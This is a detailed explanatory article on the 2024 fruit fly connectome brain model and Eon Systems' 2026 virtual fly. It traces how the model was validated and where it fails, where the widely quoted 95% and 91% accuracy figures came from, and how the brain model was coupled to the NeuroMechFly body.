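Shiu and colleagues also tested the model's predictions about water. When sugar and water drove MN9 equally hard, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, with 250 in common. The overlap suggested that thirsty flies use much of the sugar pathway to drink. For the tests, the team dried flies for three hours to make them thirsty, silenced one type of neuron at a time, and touched water to the proboscis. Silencing reduced the response for five of the six types that the model predicted were required (all except G2N-1) and made no difference for four of the five that it predicted were not (all except Usnea).

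The shared pathway also suggested that sugar-sensing neurons might contribute to drinking water, although earlier work had linked only water-sensing neurons to it. When the researchers silenced the sugar-sensing neurons, fewer flies extended their proboscis to water.

### Antennal grooming

Shiu and colleagues chose a second behavior, grooming of the antennae, because it uses a separate circuit that had not been used to set the weight. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons at their base become active and the fly brushes its antennae with its front legs. Earlier experiments had shown the main steps in this circuit. The touch neurons excite two types of brain neuron, aBN1 and aBN2, which excite descending neurons, aDN1 and aDN2, that trigger the movement.

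The researchers activated 147 of the touch neurons in the model, and all four types responded. They then silenced the 300 most active neurons one by one. Apart from aDN1 itself, only three lowered aDN1's firing by more than a fifth when silenced: aBN1, aDN2 and a cell of the aBN2 class. Using the model, and knowing only where the signal enters and leaves the brain, the researchers had identified the same few cells that biologists had found through experiments.

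The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons, JO-CE, would strongly excite aBN1 but that another, JO-F, would not. Someone reading the map alone would probably have got this wrong, because both groups connect directly to aBN1 with similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78). The team switched on each group with light in living flies while recording from aBN1, and saw the same difference.

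The model suggests that this happens because JO-F neurons also excite three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, so the two effects largely cancel out. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three neurons in the model, JO-F activated aBN1. They did not test this explanation in flies. Still, the result shows that a simulation can work out the combined effect of routes that would be hard to weigh by eye on a wiring map.

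Researchers have also used the model to study walking. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a companion study in which Sapkal and colleagues used the model to identify separate circuits that make a fly stop in different situations.

### An independent rerun

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, checked 13 of the 2024 results with a modified version of the model that used the full FlyWire map. Eight matched fully, three matched partly and two failed. Asis attributes one failure to the modified version discarding every connection of fewer than five synapses, which weakened the response to faint sugar.

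Asis also tested the model, as Shiu and colleagues had released it, against five of the 13 results, and it passed four. The miss was a small dip in one motor neuron's firing rate, about as large as the random variation between runs.

### Where the model fails

Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but it has no effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it connects strongly to another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that excites MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences Scapula, which allows Roundup to fire. This can only happen if Scapula is already active, and in the model it is silent at rest.

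This affects every circuit that works by releasing a neuron from inhibition. Adding background activity can help, but it can also disrupt other responses. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron in their BANC model random input at 2 hertz, some steering neurons began to suppress leg activity on one side, as they do in living flies. But MN9's already weak response to sugar fell to 0.35 hertz, too low to pass their test.

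**Missing neuromodulators.** Switching on or silencing Usnea strongly affects feeding in living flies, but in the model Usnea is neither sufficient nor required for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it releases one of the neuropeptides that the model leaves out. To test this, they reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone. This had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea, so a neuropeptide is the likely explanation, although they did not identify which one.

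The model treats all neurons and synapses alike, and the resulting error is easiest to see in the sense of smell. In a living fly, an odor activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons in the memory center that represent smells, and different odors activate different sets. When Asis stimulated eight of the model's odor channels one at a time, the neurons that carry smell signals to the Kenyon cells responded almost identically to all of them. The average overlap between the sets of cells activated by two odors was 0.961, where 1 means the sets are identical.

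The problem came from 44 excitatory neurons that spread activity between odor channels. In the living fly, some of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, which the model lacks, and the model treats these cells' chemical synapses as full strength. Asis reversed the sign of the neurons' output, which reduced the overlap to 0.057 but left only 0.7% of Kenyon cells active. Asis then multiplied the weights onto the Kenyon cells by eight. Minnick and colleagues had the same problem with BANC, where either of two odors activated 68% of the Kenyon cells. They solved it by cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15%. A single weight for the whole brain was good enough for feeding and grooming, but smell needed corrections for particular cell types.

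### Timing, learning and hunger

The experiments in living flies tested which routes a signal takes through the brain and whether it reaches a given output. They provide little evidence about the timing of spikes. The researchers compared average firing rates over a second with whether a fly extended its proboscis within a few seconds, and their taste recordings captured less than one image per second, so timing errors of several milliseconds would not have shown up. Such errors may not matter much for feeding, since MN9 only has to fire enough to lift the proboscis, but they matter more for walking, where the legs have to move in a precise order.

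The tests also provide no evidence about learning, because the model's synapses never change. Asis added a rule by which dopamine weakens the synapses that link an odor to a response. After 30 rounds of pairing one odor with punishment, neurons that promote approach fired at 0.3 hertz in response to that odor instead of 11.3. The wiring determined which synapses were active for each odor, but Asis had to supply the learning rule. The model has no sensors for pain, so Asis also had to supply the punishment by driving dopamine neurons directly.

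Asis could not test learning from reward because sugar activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward in flies. Christie and colleagues had reported that about 200 of these neurons responded when the weight per synapse was 0.39 mV instead of 0.275 mV. When Asis repeated that experiment with similar weights, at most 17 responded. The two versions may differ in a setting that Christie and colleagues did not specify, so it is unclear whether the wiring can carry a sugar reward signal without further changes.

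The model also leaves out hunger, which clearly affects the circuit it reproduces best. In 2022, Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on neurons along the feeding pathway in fed and hungry flies. Hungry flies extended the proboscis more often when the light activated the sugar sensors or either of two neurons that receive signals from them, G2N-1 and Clavicle. Hunger made no difference when the light activated MN9 directly. Thirst changes the pathway too. Clavicle responds to sugar but not water in a hungry fly and to both in a thirsty fly, whereas the brain model has only one version of Clavicle.

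## Where the 95% and 91% accuracy figures come from

The 95% and 91% accuracy figures that circulated with Eon's fly in March 2026 probably both come from the 2024 tests of the brain model, which had no body. Neither figure measures how well the virtual fly walks, grooms or eats.

### How the wording changed

Wissner-Gross applied the 95% figure only to the 2024 model. The passage that Human Progress reprinted describes a model that "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" but had no body. On 8 March Andregg applied the 91% figure to the new fly: "The uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy with only 4 things". The four things are the map of connections, the number of synapses in each, the labels for excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equations. These are the components of the 2024 brain model. Andregg's list leaves out the motor controllers, which Eon's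 fly needs to walk.

News sites soon also applied the 95% figure to the new fly. An early summary, Ground News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer*, credits the simulated brain with walking and feeding at "95% motor prediction accuracy". It also dates Eon's demonstration to "Wednesday, Oct. 2", the day in 2024 when the brain model appeared in *Nature*, so Ground News evidently merged the two projects. On 15 March Tangermann wrote that the 2024 researchers' model had predicted "the motor behavior of the simulated fly" with 95% accuracy, although those researchers had simulated only neurons, not a fly. A reprint in April, *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix*, repeated the sentence unchanged.

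That month the figure was also used in a third sense. Citing Eon, Wright reported in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that an AI algorithm could match the firing of the virtual neurons to the firing in a real fly's brain with 95% accuracy. This would be a much bigger achievement than anything in the 2024 paper. Showing it would require recording from neurons all over a living fly's brain and comparing them with their counterparts in the model. Shiu and colleagues recorded from only a few types of neuron and warned that the model's firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

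Other outlets used both numbers. M2now's *Flies In The Machine* gave 95% for the 2024 model and then described Eon's result as "a fly with 91% behavior accuracy". Barrientos combined them into a range of "91-95% accuracy" and credited it to the 2024 study. As late as December 2026, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* described the simulated neurons as driving a body "to walk and groom at 91% behavior accuracy". This applied the number to two specific behaviors, although nobody had published a measurement of either.

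### The screen of 106 cell types

In their methods section, Shiu and colleagues report that when they made every synapse 30% stronger, the altered model agreed with the original on 95% of its predictions. They never state an accuracy of 95%. The altered model's accuracy against experiments was 88%.

A more likely source is their screen of neurons in the fly's feeding region. That screen tested a movement, and its accuracy comes to 95%. This is an inference, because Wissner-Gross gives the figure without showing a calculation.

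The screen tested whether switching on each type of neuron activates MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. Biologists already had lines of flies that each target one type of neuron, covering 138 cell types in this region. Shiu and colleagues could find 106 of these types in the wiring map, and they crossed the lines for those types to produce flies in which light switches on the chosen cells. In the model, they drove each type at 50 hertz and counted any firing in MN9 as activation.

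The team fixed ten living females of each kind of fly to a glass slide with nail polish, shone a red laser on them, and watched for five seconds to see whether the proboscis moved. The scorers did not know which kind they were watching. If any fly responded, the team bred a second batch and checked for rostrum movement. Any extension above zero counted as a "yes".

| | Living flies extended the rostrum | Living flies did not | Total |
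|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted "yes" | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted "no" | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right for 10 + 91 = 101 of the 106 types, or 95.3%. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 86.8%, because most of the types in the screen do not move the rostrum.

The model still did much better than chance. A random pick of 11 of the 106 types would include, on average, one or two of the 14 that work. The model's 11 "yes" predictions included ten of them, so 91% of those predictions were right and it identified 71% of the types that work. These two percentages are more informative than the 95%, but they rest on small numbers. Two more misses would have lowered the 71% to 57%.

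At least three of the four misses probably come from the model's known weaknesses with inhibition and neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues name Phantom and Tentacular, which are probably inhibitory, and Usnea, which probably releases a neuropeptide.

A few of the 91 "no" predictions counted as correct may also be wrong, because ten flies is a small group. If switching on a cell type moved the rostrum in 10% of flies, a group of ten would show no response about 35% of the time.

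### What happens at other firing rates

The 95% also depends on driving the neurons at 50 hertz. When Shiu and colleagues drove them at 200 hertz, the model produced five more false positives, cell types that activated MN9 in the model but did not move the rostrum in living flies. Stronger input spreads activity further through the network, so it reaches MN9 along routes that may not matter in the animal. The table compares the two rates, assuming the ten correct "yes" predictions stayed correct.

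| | Model at 50 hertz | Model at 200 hertz | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 106 | 101 (95.3%) | 96 (90.6%) | 92 (86.8%) |
| True cases found | 10 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| "Yes" predictions that were right | 10 of 11 (91%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | None made |

Overall accuracy falls by less than five percentage points, but if a biologist used the model to choose neurons for an experiment, more than a third of its suggestions would now fail.

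At 10 hertz, only six cell types activated MN9 in the model, so it missed at least eight of the 14 true cases, and its overall accuracy was again a little over 90%. Shiu and colleagues summarize the screen as "greater than 90% accuracy", which is true at all three rates, and 95% is the highest of the three figures. The team scored movement rather than firing in the living flies, so the screen can't show which rate is closest to the firing rate the laser produced.

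The result also depends on whether the model treats glutamate as inhibitory or excitatory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, the share of inactive cell types that the model wrongly labelled "yes" rose from 1% to 16%. That is about 15 false positives, which alone outnumber the 14 mistakes made by always answering "no".

### The 91% and the 84%

The 91% is easier to trace, because the 2024 paper contains it. Shiu and colleagues counted 164 predictions that they could check by experiment, and 91% agreed with the results. Andregg did not give a source, but the number is the same and so are the four ingredients. (The share of correct "yes" predictions in the screen is also 91%, which is probably a coincidence.)

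The screen accounts for 106 of the 164 predictions, so its many easy "no" answers raise the overall accuracy. Shiu and colleagues pointed this out and reported 84% accuracy without the screen.

These percentages fit the counts in the screen. If the model was right on 150 of the 164 predictions, it scored 91.5% overall. Subtracting the screen's 101 correct predictions leaves 49 correct out of the other 58, or 84.5%. Both match the published figures once the decimals are dropped. With 149 correct, the second score would have been 83%. The model therefore made about 14 mistakes, five in the screen's 106 predictions and nine in the other 58.

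The 84% figure better reflects how the model performed on the taste and grooming experiments described in the previous section. But it also needs a baseline, because the score expected from guessing depends on how many of those 58 answers were "yes".

None of these percentages measures the accuracy of the animation. The 164 predictions concerned feeding and antennal grooming, and most were only about whether activating one type of neuron lifts part of the proboscis. The flies in the screen were stuck to a slide, so they could not walk, and they were not offered food. The grooming experiments compared activity in particular neurons, not the movements of the front legs. Eon then added a body, motor controllers and hand-picked values to link them to the brain model. Any of these could make the virtual fly's behavior more or less realistic, so the accuracy of the whole system could be higher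 than 91% or much lower.

### Complaints about the figure, and Eon's answer

The Verge's reporter, who had spent much of a master's degree studying animal behavior, could not work out what "91% behavior accuracy" meant. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, noted that Eon's technical post had not explained the figure, and told The Verge that the company should compare the virtual fly with real data using "clearly defined metrics". Bates co-wrote the 2024 paper and is therefore familiar with the model.

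A commenter on Wissner-Gross's essay at The Innermost Loop admired the 2024 study but called the 95% claim misleading, because the model had predicted only a couple of types of behavior, with one input and one output at a time. This describes the screen accurately but is slightly unfair to the paper as a whole, which also tested combinations such as sugar with bitter.

Eon does not seem to have answered the question. Its technical post contains neither percentage. When The Verge put the experts' criticisms to Andregg, he conceded that the work "isn't a perfect replica of a fly", but the article gives no definition of the figure. Eon writes in the post that it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful a brain emulation is, and that it plans to ask for comments. Such a framework could define what a future percentage means, but it would not supply the missing measurements for the March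 fly.

### What a behavioral score would need

To calculate an accuracy percentage for the virtual fly, researchers would first have to record living flies in a similar arena, with food in the same places and dust on their antennae. They would then choose what to compare, preferably before looking at the virtual fly's results. For walking, they could measure speed, the order in which the legs step, and how long each foot stays on the ground. For grooming and feeding, they could measure how soon a bout starts after the fly meets dust or sugar, how long it lasts, and what the fly does next. They could also compare the flies' paths to food, including how often the flies turn and how direct the paths are.

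Living flies differ from one another, so a virtual fly shouldn't have to match any one animal exactly. "91% accuracy" might reasonably mean that the virtual fly falls within the normal range of living flies on 91% of the chosen measures. Other definitions are possible, so readers need to know which one the company used.

Eon's walking controllers are slightly modified versions of ones that researchers had trained to imitate real flies, so a high score for leg movements would mostly reflect the quality of the controllers. Measuring when the simulated fly stops, which way it turns and how long it grooms would test the brain model better, as long as Eon had not set those behaviors by hand.

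Grooming shows why the distinction is necessary. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes Özdil's research on how flies coordinate several body parts while grooming. The results suggest that central circuits largely plan the movement in advance instead of correcting it from moment to moment. A virtual fly could reproduce this coordination from a recorded movement, without any such circuit. To credit the brain model, researchers would need to show that its activity produced the coordination.

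The test should also include situations that were not used to tune the system, such as food in a new place or two attractive smells at once. Mineault describes a later demonstration in which a simulated fly brain plays the video game Beat Saber. Its creator said that it was overtrained on one music track and did not work on others, and it made little use of what it saw. Testing it only on the practised track would not have revealed these problems.

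Finally, the score needs a baseline for comparison. In the screen, the simplest possible rule scored 87%, and a simple rule might do well in Eon's arena too. One candidate is the three-rule script for grooming, feeding and walking in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Another is a randomly connected network. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network, because the company had not published the details of how it built the fly.

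The arena would have to be demanding enough to separate these candidates. The Carboncopies Foundation suspects that Eon's environment may offer only one sensible action at each moment: groom when there is dust, follow the cue when there is one, and eat on reaching the food. A good brain model and a crude script would score nearly the same there. The foundation also argues that excellent behavior alone would not validate an emulation, because its neurons should also fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. Checking this would require recordings of brain activity as well as videos of movement.

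## How the brain model was joined to a virtual body

The fly's body is NeuroMechFly v2, free software from Pavan Ramdya's group at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Eon used a few neurons in the brain model to steer it. The body could walk, turn and find the source of a smell before Eon attached the brain model, so judging the demonstration means working out which parts of the fly's behavior came from the brain model and which came with the body.

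### A body from an X-ray scan

The EPFL group started with an adult female fly in a block of resin. They X-rayed her from many angles, as a hospital CT scanner does, and turned the scan into a three-dimensional surface. They then cut the surface into body parts and put joints between them.

Eon's figure of 87 joints matches the total in the NeuroMechFly documentation. Each direction of movement is counted separately, so a joint that can bend, twist and swing sideways counts three times. The legs have 66 of the 87, the antennae 18 and the neck three. Only seven of the 11 joints in each leg have a motor, and the other four, in the foot, bend passively.

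The body has motors instead of muscles. A program gives each motor a target angle, and the motor pushes the joint toward it. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) point out in *The embodied brain* that modelers often have to choose the strength of such motors because it is hard to measure in an animal.

The list includes no joints for the proboscis or the wings. *NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024), which describes the body, says that feeding and flight were "not yet implemented", although the software could support them. Yet ForkLog's *Researchers Upload Simulated Fly Brain into a ‘Matrix’* describes the fly in Eon's video as drinking with its proboscis. Eon must have added this movement, but its technical post gives the same total of 87 joints and does not explain how the proboscis moves.

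### How the body walks

The virtual fly's walk is based on a real fly's. Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed a female walking straight along a 12 mm corridor, with prisms for walls so that the recording showed three sides of her. They cut out 16 steps from 0.3 seconds of this walk and discarded seven that did not end close enough to where they began. They used the rest to make one standard step each for the front, middle and hind legs. The virtual fly walks by repeating these standard steps.

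Each leg has an oscillator, a short repeating calculation that sets how far the leg has got through its step. The six oscillators influence one another so that three legs stand while the other three swing. Each foot sticks to the ground while its leg stands and lets go when the leg swings. This adhesion let the virtual fly climb a vertical wall, whereas without it the fly slipped on slopes as gentle as 30 degrees.

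The controller has two more rules for rough ground. If one leg reaches down much further than the others, it has probably gone into a gap, and the controller lifts it. If a swinging leg hits something, the controller raises it higher.

To steer all this, a brain model or any other program has to supply only two numbers, one for the left legs and one for the right. Stimpfling and Wang-Chen, in *Encapsulating custom code into Gym environments*, a tutorial for the software, explain what the controller does with each number, δ:

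step size = |δ| × size of the recorded step

direction = forward if δ is positive, otherwise backward

If both numbers are 1, the fly walks straight ahead with steps of the recorded size. In the tutorial's example, the left number is 1.2 and the right is 0.2, so the left legs take much longer steps and the fly turns right. Every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, the controller uses these two numbers to calculate 42 joint angles and whether each of the six feet should stick. Stimpfling and Wang-Chen call this a "very simplified model of turning".

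### Finding food without a wiring map

Wang-Chen and colleagues also gave the body eyes and a sense of smell. Each eye is a camera whose picture the software reduces to 721 points, about the number of facets in a fly's eye. Odor sensors sit on the antennae and the maxillary palps, a pair of small organs near the mouth. The group then tested the virtual fly on a series of tasks, most of which didn't use a wiring map.

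In one task, the fly had to reach an attractive odor while avoiding two unpleasant ones. For each odor, the program compared the two sides of the head:

s = gain × (left − right) / average of left and right

The gain was −500 for the attractive odor and 80 for the unpleasant ones. The program added the results and turned the fly right if the total was positive and left if it was negative. For example, when the attractive odor was stronger on the left, the total was negative and the fly turned left, toward the odor. This was enough for the fly to reach the source.

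For a harder task with an obstacle and rough ground, the group trained a small neural network by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The network controlled only how sharply the simulated fly turned, while the oscillators still moved the legs. The paper illustrates nine runs, eight of which succeeded. EPFL announced these results in *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* (2024), 16 months before Eon's video.

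So a virtual fly that walks convincingly to its food is not, by itself, evidence of a working brain model. Eon used a simulated brain in place of the formula or the trained network, and added a choice between several behaviors in one run. The next section covers experiments that replace the fly's wiring with something else.

### The 15-millisecond loop

Eon Systems describes a loop of four steps, which the software repeats about 67 times for each second of simulated time.

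1. The program checks what is happening to the body and activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg, for instance, activates sugar-sensing neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, using the equations described earlier.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as a forward speed.
4. The motor controllers carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds while MuJoCo, the physics engine, calculates how the body moves. The body's new position changes what the senses report, and the loop starts again.

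Eon warns that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviors, though it does not name them. That rate is probably fast enough for steering. At the tutorial's default of 12 steps a second, each step takes 83 milliseconds, so the brain model could change its command five or six times during a step. The EPFL group's odor-following program updated its turns only every 50 milliseconds. Recovering from a stumble requires faster responses, but the walking controller handles that without the brain model.

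A bigger difficulty is that a firing rate is hard to measure in 15 milliseconds. A neuron that fires at 67 hertz produces, on average, one spike in each pass through the loop. If it produces two, its apparent rate doubles to 133 hertz, and if it produces none, its apparent rate is zero. A program that converted each count directly into a turn would make the fly jerk from side to side. Eon presumably averages the counts over several passes, though it doesn't say so in its post. Averaging would smooth the movement but delay the response.

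### Getting taste, dust and vision into the brain model

The published body had no sense of taste, so Eon had to add one, along with the dust. For each stimulus, Eon also had to decide which neurons to activate and how fast they should fire.

Biologists have largely answered the first question. They know which neurons detect sugar, and which touch neurons at the base of the antennae lead a fly to groom. Nobody has an equally good answer to the second question, and Eon says it chose these values by hand. Different values can change what the brain model does, as they did in the 2024 screen of feeding neurons.

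For vision, Eon used a separate model that Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024. It covers tens of thousands of neurons, of 64 cell types, in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Like the brain model, it takes its connections from a wiring map. Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength, but Lappalainen and colleagues used machine learning to adjust the values missing from the map until the network could detect motion. The trained network predicted the activity of real neurons across the motion system.

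Wang-Chen and colleagues had already connected this visual model to the body and used it to make one virtual fly follow another. Their program identified the parts of the visual field where the neurons' activity differed sharply from normal, treated them as the other fly's position, and steered toward it. The fly succeeded in all 11 trials on flat ground, but on uneven blocks it usually failed unless the program also steadied its head.

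The visual model can therefore guide the body if a suitable program interprets its output. Eon instead fed that output into the matching neurons of the whole-brain model. This produced the "decorative" activity in the video, and the fly would presumably reach the banana just as well without visual input.

### The neurons that Eon reads

On the output side, Eon relies on a handful of neurons whose roles biologists had already studied.

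| Behavior | Neurons | What the brain model provides | What other software provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | DNa01 and DNa02 | Which way to turn, and how strongly | Different steps on the two sides |
| Walking | oDN1 | Forward speed | The order of the steps, the joint angles and the grip of the feet |
| Grooming | Antennal descending neurons, such as aDN1 | When to groom | The movement of the front legs |
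| Feeding | MN9 | When to feed | The movement of the proboscis |

All of these except MN9 are descending neurons. If each of the four descending types in the table is a left-right pair, Eon controls the fly's steering, walking and grooming with eight of the 1,303 descending neurons in the map. Eon has experimented with a few others, including the giant fiber, which triggers escape.

The two types of steering neuron are a reasonable choice, but they have different roles. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues found that one type predicts gentle, sustained turns and the other predicts brief, sharp ones. Simply adding their activity together would lose this difference, and Eon does not say how it combines them.

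It is less clear where the grooming movement came from. The walking controller cannot groom, although the first version of NeuroMechFly could replay grooming that researchers had recorded from a real fly. Wissner-Gross, in the essay passage that Human Progress reprinted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, credits research by Özdil and colleagues on how flies coordinate their body parts. Eon's post says only that its controllers learned to mimic particular behaviors. The hobbyist described earlier had the same body but not Eon's controllers, which may be why that fly's front legs flailed.

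Eon also had to decide how strongly each neuron should affect the body. Eon has not published its values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that the left DNa02 fires 40 hertz faster than the right one, and that both sides of the body start with a δ of 1. If each extra hertz lowers the left δ by 0.01, it falls to 0.6, and the fly curves to the left. If each extra hertz lowers it by 0.03, it falls to −0.2, so the left legs step backward and the fly turns almost on the spot. The brain activity is identical in both cases, so a viewer who sees a well-judged turn cannot tell whether it is due to the wiring or to the choice of conversion.

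Eon acknowledges the problem and suggests that researchers could reduce it by recording from descending neurons in living flies while measuring the flies' movements, then using the measured relationship instead of a guess.

### From dust to grooming and back to walking

The grooming episode in the video shows how the parts work together, and where Eon's account has gaps.

At first the fly walks, with oDN1 setting its speed and DNa01 and DNa02 steering it toward the food. Because the model's neurons are silent at rest, some input has to keep oDN1 firing. The technical post does not say whether that input is the invisible taste cues or a constant signal that Eon added to make the fly walk.

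As virtual dust collects on the fly, the program stimulates the touch neurons of the antennae. Their spikes excite aBN1 and aBN2, brain neurons in the grooming circuit that Hampel and colleagues identified in 2015. These neurons then excite the antennal descending neurons. Each step takes time, so the signal may need more than one pass through the loop to reach the output.

When the antennal descending neurons are active enough, presumably above a threshold that Eon chose, the fly stops and brushes its antennae with its front legs. The fly may stop because activity in the brain model silences oDN1, which is plausible given that Sapkal and colleagues found circuits that halt a walking fly. Or Eon may have written a rule that grooming takes priority over walking. Both would look the same on screen, but the stop would be a result of the fly's wiring only in the first case.

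For the fly to finish grooming, the virtual world needs another rule that removes the dust. The touch neurons then stop firing. Activity in the model fades quickly without input, so the grooming signal should fade within a few passes. The fly then resumes walking. When it reaches the banana, sugar activates its taste neurons, which excite MN9, and the fly feeds.

The fly grooms before it eats because it gets dusty before it reaches the food, so the brain model needs no plan or memory to produce this sequence.

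### Where the car analogy holds and where it fails

Eon compares its handful of output neurons to the controls of a car. An observer can work out roughly where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because a living fly's brain doesn't set every joint angle either. According to Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila*, circuits outside the brain generate the walking rhythm, and the brain sends commands that direct it. A researcher who only wants to predict a fly's path might reasonably leave out the leg circuits.

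But a car has a few separate controls, and engineers know exactly how far the wheels turn when the steering wheel does. A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, and many of them work in groups. EPFL's *Fruit fly brain shows how simple commands turn into complex behaviors* describes research on how networks of neurons turn simple signals from the brain into coordinated actions. Eon cites the same line of work, by Braun and colleagues, who found that some command neurons recruit many other descending neurons. Eon's brain model may well simulate some of this recruitment, since it includes those neurons and their connections within the brain, but the readout leaves out nearly all of those neurons.

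The analogy also leaves out ascending neurons, which in a living fly carry information to the brain about what the legs are doing. NeuroMechFly can supply this kind of information, and Wang-Chen and colleagues used it to steady the virtual fly's head and estimate how far the fly had walked. Eon describes inputs from taste, touch on the antennae and vision, with smell as a possible addition, but its post mentions no signal from the leg joints to the brain model.

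If Eon kept the published steps, its fly has the body shape of one female, the walk of a second and the brain wiring of a third. This isn't a problem for a general model of a fly, but it makes the simulation hard to describe as a copy of any particular fly.

The brain model determines, at most, which behavior the fly performs, when that behavior starts and stops, how fast the fly walks and which way it turns. The controllers supply the gait and the joint angles. The fly's balance comes from the gait, the adhesive feet and the physics engine. The most striking thing in the video is the lifelike leg movement, which is evidence that the controllers work well. Only the timing and direction of the behavior could be evidence about the brain model, and both also depend on values that Eon chose.

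### Was it reinforcement learning?

Wright quotes Wissner-Gross as writing that the fly "is not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". A policy here is a trained program that chooses actions.

The statement is correct for the whole-brain model as Shiu and colleagues published it, since they did not train it. (Lappalainen and colleagues did train the visual model, but it hardly affects the behavior.) The dispute is about the body. Eon Systems says it slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing walking controllers, and that these had been "trained to imitate the walking behavior of the fly". The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network) to join the parts and to train networks to emulate a walking fly.

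The two accounts of the walking could both be true, because researchers often use reinforcement learning to train a network to imitate a real animal, rewarding it for matching the animal's recorded movements. A team at the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind built a different virtual fly this way. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024) explains that the team trained a network to mimic real flies, and that the network now converts commands such as a walking speed into leg movements. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, also used deep reinforcement learning to make a virtual body imitate the joint movements of walking flies.

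Neither account quite fits the walking controller that EPFL published. It replays recorded steps using oscillators and a few rules, and it does not learn. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the Janelia fly, *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, call it "heuristically designed", meaning that people worked out its rules. Either Eon used "trained" loosely, for a controller built from recordings, or it replaced more of the controller than "slight modifications" suggests.

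Accounts conflict on how Eon connected the brain model to the body. Eon says it chose the conversion from neural activity to movement by hand, and mentions reinforcement learning as an alternative. The Transmitter's wording suggests that Eon used reinforcement learning for this step. Eon's account is probably more reliable because it is first-hand and more specific, but only the unreleased code could show which is correct.

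Whichever account is right, Wissner-Gross's sentence is misleading about what viewers saw. The legs walked and groomed, and Eon says those movements came from controllers that imitate real flies. "Mimicking biology" describes that part of the system fairly well.

### Other limits that Eon acknowledges

Some of the limitations Eon describes in its post, such as the lack of hunger and learning, come from the 2024 brain model. A living fly stops eating when it is full, but nothing in the 2024 model would make the virtual fly stop as long as sugar kept touching its taste neurons. The virtual fly also wouldn't get better at finding the banana, even if Eon put it in the same place a hundred times.

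The body and its connection to the brain are also limited. Eon uses only a small subset of the fly's senses and a handful of its behaviors. Its post is a little inconsistent about escape. It lists escape among the commands that the output neurons control, but Eon had not yet implemented it in the body.

Eon expects that reproducing a broad range of behavior will take more than wiring, such as additional learning, more recordings of neural activity and more detailed connections to the body. It also suggests adding the nerve cord, which would let simulated neurons take over some of the walking controller's work.

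## Tests of whether the fly's own wiring is needed

The virtual body already has programs for walking and grooming, so the three-rule script for grooming, feeding and walking could produce much the same video as Eon's brain model. The script would need a fourth rule to reach the banana, such as turning toward the side where the taste is stronger.

An experimenter can tell the brain model from the script only in situations where the two would make the fly behave differently. One is food that is both sweet and bitter. The script would make the fly eat because the food contains sugar. In the brain model, strong bitter input shuts down MN9, so the fly should refuse the food, as a living fly does. Another test is to damage the brain model by silencing aBN1, which has no counterpart in the script. This weakens the grooming signal, so the fly should groom less. Eon's video includes neither test.

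A programmer could add "unless the food is bitter" to the script, and a rule for every other known fact about flies. A test therefore favors the brain model only if nobody has written the answer into either program. Shiu and colleagues ran such tests in 2024. For example, they predicted the effect of the Ir94e taste neurons and then checked it in living flies. But those predictions came from the brain model alone, and Eon has not reported any new predictions that depend on the body.

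### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Brunton and colleagues showed that a virtual fly's walking is weak evidence about the network driving it. They drove a virtual fly with the wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs. They call the result a digital sphinx, after the mythical creature with parts from different animals. The Transmitter reports that the team started in December 2025 and that Brunton hurried to finish the preprint when Eon's video came out. *eLife* published it with reviews in August 2026.

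The body is the Janelia fly, not the one Eon used. Its 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing. The program mixes these readings at random and feeds the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whatever those neurons normally detect. The signals then pass through the worm's own wiring, where the connection strengths are fixed and depend on synapse counts. An artificial neural network, the decoder, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 motors in the fly's legs.

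Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning that rewarded it when the fly's joints moved like those of real walking flies. The worm network was already connected during training, so the decoder could adapt to whatever signals the network produced.

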